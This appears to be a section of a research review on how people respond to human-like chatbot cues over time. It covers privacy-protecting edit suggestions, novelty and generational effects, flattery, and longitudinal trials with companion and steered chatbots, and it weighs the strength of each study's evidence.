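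A larger experiment found that specific suggestions protected people better than a general opportunity to edit. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews, which some may have wanted to hide. One group could not change their answers afterwards, and another could edit them freely. For a third group, a language model flagged identifying details and suggested alternatives, such as "young adult" instead of "18 years old".

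The suggestions reduced identifying information without making the answers noticeably less relevant or clear. Free editing sometimes increased it, because people elaborated and revealed something new. People who received suggestions did more to protect their privacy than the others but did not feel more in control of it. Users' sense of safety may therefore be a poor measure of whether a privacy tool works.

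Participants in this experiment edited their answers only after the interview, so the tool changed what the researchers received but not what participants had typed to the chatbot. Editing afterward is useful in a study that promises to discard the original transcript, but less useful with a commercial chatbot whose operator already has every message. Li and colleagues also told participants in advance that they could edit their answers, which may have made some of them less careful during the interview.

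Dash and colleagues propose a tool that would act earlier by rewording a question so it no longer reveals anything sensitive about the person asking. In tests with language models, more than 94% of the reworded questions succeeded, but the researchers did not test whether people would accept the new wording.

Rewording works best when the request doesn't depend on the sensitive detail. A student who wants to know what a housing contract says about repairs can delete a social security number and get the same answer. Someone who wants advice about depression can leave out their name and employer, but they still have to mention the depression. The panel tested by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues detected names, contact details, dates of birth and social security numbers, but was designed to ignore health and financial information. Much of what people reveal when they treat a chatbot as a companion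 would therefore not trigger a warning.

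## How the effects change as people get used to the technology

Most experiments on human-like cues last less than an hour, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day for months. If people respond to voices, names and warmth mainly because talking machines are new to them, the response will be strong at first and fade with exposure, which researchers call a novelty effect. Short experiments would then overestimate how much these cues matter in everyday use.

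People can get used to a technology in at least four ways. A device can become ordinary in a society, as the desktop computer did between the 1990s and the 2020s. A generation can grow up with it. A person can gain experience with computers in general, or can talk to one particular system repeatedly. A teenager who opens a companion app for the first time has grown up with talking machines but has no experience with that app. Some of the disagreement about novelty comes from using evidence about one kind of familiarity to support a claim about another.

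### When a device becomes ordinary

Heyselaar thinks people respond socially to a technology while it is emerging and stop once it is ordinary. She proposed this novelty account to explain why her participants in 2022 were no more polite to the computer that had taught them than to another one. The Stanford students in the original experiment worked on computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and were not used to one that taught them, tested them and praised itself. Heyselaar warns that chatbots and robots could lose their social effect within a generation.

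To support this, she sorts earlier experiments by how new the technology was at the time. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This pattern is weaker than it looks, because few people had much experience of chatbots in 2003 or of robots in 2021, so both were arguably still new. Unless researchers decide in advance how to measure novelty, they can call any technology old once people fail to respond to it socially.

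Heyselaar also cites studies in which individuals tired of a particular machine. Children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. A new class that had never met the robot might be just as excited at first, so these results don't show that children become indifferent to new robots as robots become common.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) proposed an alternative account before the replication, in *Building a Stronger CASA*. They agree with Nass and Moon that people often respond mindlessly, but argue that decades of practice have taught people social scripts for dealing with machines that are separate from those of human conversation. For example, someone may give a voice assistant curt orders out of habit, without first reflecting that it has no feelings to hurt.

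Both accounts can explain the missing politeness, since a script for computers need not include sparing their feelings. If novelty is the explanation, people's social responses to a technology should weaken as it ages. If people learn scripts, their responses should instead settle into new and regular habits, which they may carry over to machines they have never used. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out what these scripts are. Until they do, the script theory is hard to refute, because any difference between how people treat machines and how they treat each other could be attributed to a machine script.

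*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* offers a third reading, in which people still respond socially but need stronger cues than they did in the 1990s. Its evidence comes from one engineer's two months with an AI agent he had built and added to his group chats, and from twelve interviews with people in those chats. One friend was hurt that the agent had not reacted to a photo of her baby. Her story shows that a machine can still provoke a social response in 2026, but without a comparison it can't show that people now need stronger cues or which cue caused her reaction.

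*One size fits all?* (2026) reports that people treated robots less considerately than they treated humans. It cites Heyselaar's novelty account and also suggests that robots may no longer count as emerging technology. However, a gap between machines and people is not evidence that social responses have faded, since Shechtman and Horowitz found a large gap in 2003. A better test would give people an old device and a new one in the same year, with identical scripts and cues, and see whether people are polite only to the new one.

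### Growing up with talking machines

People who grew up with voice assistants might find human-like machines unremarkable or take to them more readily than their parents did. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared 1,530 American adults from four generations, using the same design as the 2024 experiment on voice and the word "I".

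Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, rated the chatbot as less competent, human-like, natural, conscious and lifelike than older participants did. They also trusted it less and thought its answers less accurate. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 78, rated it as more anthropomorphic. Boomers were more likely to say they would check its answers about medication and health, while Gen Z were more likely to say they would check its answers about cooking.

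The cues, however, seemed to work alike in every generation. Adding a voice made the chatbot seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, while the chatbot's use of "I" had no general effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that growing up with talking machines makes people immune to a voice. If the four groups were equally large, the margin of error for the difference between Gen Z and everyone else in the voice's effect on anthropomorphism would be about 0.23 standard deviations, which is larger than the voice's whole effect in the 2024 experiment (about 0.17). The comparison could therefore have missed the difference even if the voice had no effect on Gen Z.

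The 2026 result may not be independent of the earlier one, because its 1,530 participants could be a subset of the 2,165 in the 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues. The two papers share several researchers, and their findings about voice and "I" match. The age groups also suggest that the data are older than the paper. Most definitions start Gen Z with people born in 1997, who turned 26 in 2023 and would be 29 in 2026. The matching results should not count as a replication unless the researchers confirm that the participants were different people, though none of this evidence proves that the samples overlap.

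It is also unclear whether the differences come from generation or age. The full article, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, reports that other demographic differences did not explain them. The researchers also tested whether generation or age in years fitted the ratings better, but a 22-year-old in the sample is both young and a member of Gen Z, so a better statistical fit can't show which matters. Gen Z may become more trusting with age if young adults are always more sceptical, but their scepticism may last if it comes from growing up with the technology.

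Young people are apparently more likely than older people to turn to chatbots for company, even though they rate them as less human-like. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The odds of having done so fell by about 2% with each year of age, which makes them roughly 45% lower for someone thirty years older.

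### Experienced users and flattery

Experienced computer users can be more susceptible to a computer's flattery than inexperienced users, contrary to what most people would expect. In a 2004 study by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, which Johnson and Gardner (2007) recount in *The Media Equation and team formation*, experienced users who were flattered felt better, tended to believe the flattery and judged the computer's performance more favourably. Inexperienced users did not show this pattern.

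Their explanation is "overlearning". A person who has done something many times can do it with less attention, and so is more likely to respond to a compliment out of habit. A beginner has to concentrate on the machine, and this may constantly remind them that it is a machine. If this is right, practice could make some social responses stronger, which we would not expect if they came only from novelty.

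A second experiment gives only weak support. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, had sixty students work alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included the computer. They found no significant differences until they split the students by experience. Among the 28 experienced students, those with a computer teammate had a lower opinion of the computer's information and moved less towards its suggestions than the others, contrary to Johnson and Gardner's prediction.

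They interpret this as the "black sheep effect", in which people are especially harsh on a member of their own group who lets the group down. On that reading, rejecting the computer's advice is a sign of treating it as a person. But accepting the advice would also have counted as a social response, so either result would have fit the theory. With only about nine experienced students per condition and many measures, chance is a simpler explanation.

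The flattery result is compatible with Heyselaar's account, because experience with computers is different from experience with computers that behave socially. Someone who had spent years with spreadsheets by 2004 could work without much thought but had probably received few compliments from software, whereas today's experienced chatbot users have received thousands. Repeating the flattery experiment with them would show whether practice still strengthens the response when flattery from software is familiar. Comparing heavy and light users would not be enough, because people who enjoy a chatbot's company will tend to use it more. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have sought companionship from it, but seeking companionship could have led to heavy use, resulted from it, or both.

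### Getting to know one chatbot

Before language models, studies that followed the same people over days or weeks had already given mixed results. Walters and colleagues found in 2009 that people let a short robot come closer than a tall one, but Lombard and Xu report in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (2021) that the difference disappeared over three weeks of repeated trials. Gambino and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Lim (2019) in which people did not trust a smartphone assistant at first but came to trust it over two months.

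Croes and Antheunis (2021) studied whether people can become friends with a chatbot. They asked 118 participants, mostly students, to talk to Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. According to Tilburg University, this social chatbot had won the Loebner Prize, a competition for human-like conversation, four times. Participants were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of intimacy, believability and likeability fell with each conversation.

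Participants may have tired of Mitsuku because it was not very good, even though this looks like a novelty effect. Mitsuku ran on hand-written rules, and such systems soon repeat themselves. Getting bored with one repetitive chatbot is different from getting used to chatbots in general, so a chatbot that can keep up a varied conversation might hold people's interest for longer.

*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022) reports more favourable results. Interviews with 25 Replika users over twelve weeks showed that relationships formed gradually and that people began to disclose personal things at different times. But the study examined how such relationships form, so people who had tried Replika and lost interest were unlikely to take part. The Mitsuku participants, by contrast, kept talking because researchers had asked them to.

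*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) avoided that problem by randomly assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After one week and after two, the Replika group expressed more desire for company and support than the word-game group (about 1.95 against 1.5 on a five-point scale). After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly. The effect may have faded, but a nonsignificant result from only 155 people is weak evidence that the difference had disappeared.

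People who had felt more need for company before the trial attributed more human qualities to Replika. The correlation was 0.34 on day 7 and 0.38 on day 21, so two more weeks of contact did not weaken it. There was no such link for the word games. The trial provides little evidence about disclosure, because Guingrich and Graziano asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive.

Each of these studies tested only one version of a chatbot, so they can't separate a change in the effect of a human-like cue from a change in how people respond to the chatbot overall. For example, people could tire of warm and cold chatbots at the same rate, and the warm one would keep its full advantage. Testing this would require measuring people's responses to several versions repeatedly over time.

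### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial that compared three versions of a chatbot. The 992 participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

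People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whichever version they used. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days, roughly a third of the spread between people. They also found the chatbot more competent and useful, reported deeper conversations and said they were more willing to follow its advice. Their messages also came to include more personal details, so the evidence for increased disclosure is not only self-reported. After the trial, they found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI.

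Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness or to how deep people felt the conversations were. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove several of the changes more than personalisation did. Their evidence on exposure is weaker, though, because they randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot but gave everyone five sessions, leaving no group with fewer sessions for comparison.

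The topics also changed from day to day. The first task on the researchers' list was to describe an ideal relationship, and the third was to discuss boundaries with a particular person in one's life. If participants took the topics in that order, they had more reason to give personal details as the week went on. A trial could separate the effect of the topic from the effect of familiarity by shuffling the topics, or by having some people start on the third day.

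Personalisation affected users' willingness to follow the chatbot's advice about as much as exposure did. After the first session, users of the two personalised versions were less willing to follow advice than users of the plain version, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. Over the whole trial, willingness among the plain version's users rose by about 0.32 points. The version with a memory had instructions to personalise its answers, which the plain version lacked, but it had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session, so its disadvantage cannot have come from what it remembered. Willingness rose faster among users of the version with a questionnaire profile than among the plain version's users, so the gap between them narrowed.

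Memory may also have encouraged disclosure. The number of personal details users shared rose about 60% faster with the version that remembered earlier conversations than with the plain one. Users of the version with memory did not report deeper conversations, so they may have revealed more without noticing. The faster rise was an exploratory result, and the difference in the average number of details over the whole trial was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

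The trial doesn't show whether people became more likely to accept bad advice over time, because the researchers tested this only once, after the last session. They counted how many impossible suggestions for using a household object people accepted, and the three groups did not differ. To find out whether familiarity makes users more deferential, researchers would have to plant errors throughout a trial. Regular users might check a chatbot less because it has usually been right, or they might learn which questions it gets wrong.

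### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to showing how the effect of a human-like persona changes with time. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by varying the amount of a steering vector, a chosen pattern added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the pattern made the model's replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it made them colder. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

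The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed an interest in the user. Because the trial tested these cues together, it can't show which of them mattered. The researchers also randomly assigned people to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier chats.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of this change came from falling ratings for the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from rising ratings for the colder ones. Each person used only one version, so they may have begun to judge it by what they had come to expect. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the two types at any point in the month.

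People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was slightly faster with the warmer versions. Yet they became sadder when conversations ended, again slightly more with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern seen in some addictions. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot, so they might have felt no sadder if the trial had continued.

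Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more and liking it less over the month. That is lower than the roughly 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since about 68% of participants came to want it more and 41% came to like it less. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more informative, because relationship-seeking models raised the odds of this pattern by 28%, although the evidence was only moderately strong (one-sided p = 0.025).

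At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. In a separate trial with only one conversation per person, the odds were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. Saying goodbye to a machine is much like being polite to it, so this is some evidence that politeness can increase with familiarity. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, and a farewell is more natural after twenty conversations than after one.

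The persona had small effects on the behaviours closest to deference and disclosure. Relationship-seeking raised reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by 2.7 points out of 100, and comfort with sharing personal information by 2.5. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points and comfort with sharing by 6.7. The effect of topic on comfort with sharing also grew, from 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. These results are self-reported, but they suggest that the topics people regularly discuss with a chatbot affect disclosure more than its warmth does.

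Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and lower with the most extreme one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below this peak. They also point out that developers often train models on people's preferences after a single conversation, when a warm persona has its greatest advantage.

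### What faded and what grew

| Chatbot and period | Fell | Rose | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsuku, three weeks | Intimacy, believability, likeability | – | – |
| DeepMind's advice chatbot, five days | – | Closeness, disclosure, willingness to take advice | Appropriateness of replies |
| Replika, three weeks | Possibly the extra desire for company | – | Link between wanting company and anthropomorphism |
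| Steered Llama model, four weeks | Feeling understood; the warm versions' lead in engagement | Sadness when conversations end | Helpfulness; seeing the model as a friend or a tool |

The rise in closeness over five days and the decline in feeling understood over four weeks can both be true. Kirk and colleagues measured feelings of understanding once a week, so they would have missed any rise in the first few days. People may grow closer to a chatbot during the first week and then slowly become disappointed. But the two trials used different models, questions and topics. Confirming this pattern would require a trial in which participants answer the same questions every day for a month or more.

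A persona can apparently become less entertaining while continuing to make AI systems in general seem more human. People who used a relationship-seeking model for four weeks were more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, scoring about 5 points out of 100 higher than people who used a colder one. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious.

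None of the four trials in the table lasted longer than a month, and people use commercial chatbots for much longer than that. The chatbot may also change in that time. *The User-In-Context Framework* points out that a system with a memory adapts to its user, so by the five-hundredth conversation the user is responding partly to the results of earlier ones. Companies also update their models, sometimes without telling users. Kirk and colleagues could keep their model the same for four weeks, but someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has talked to several different models under one name.
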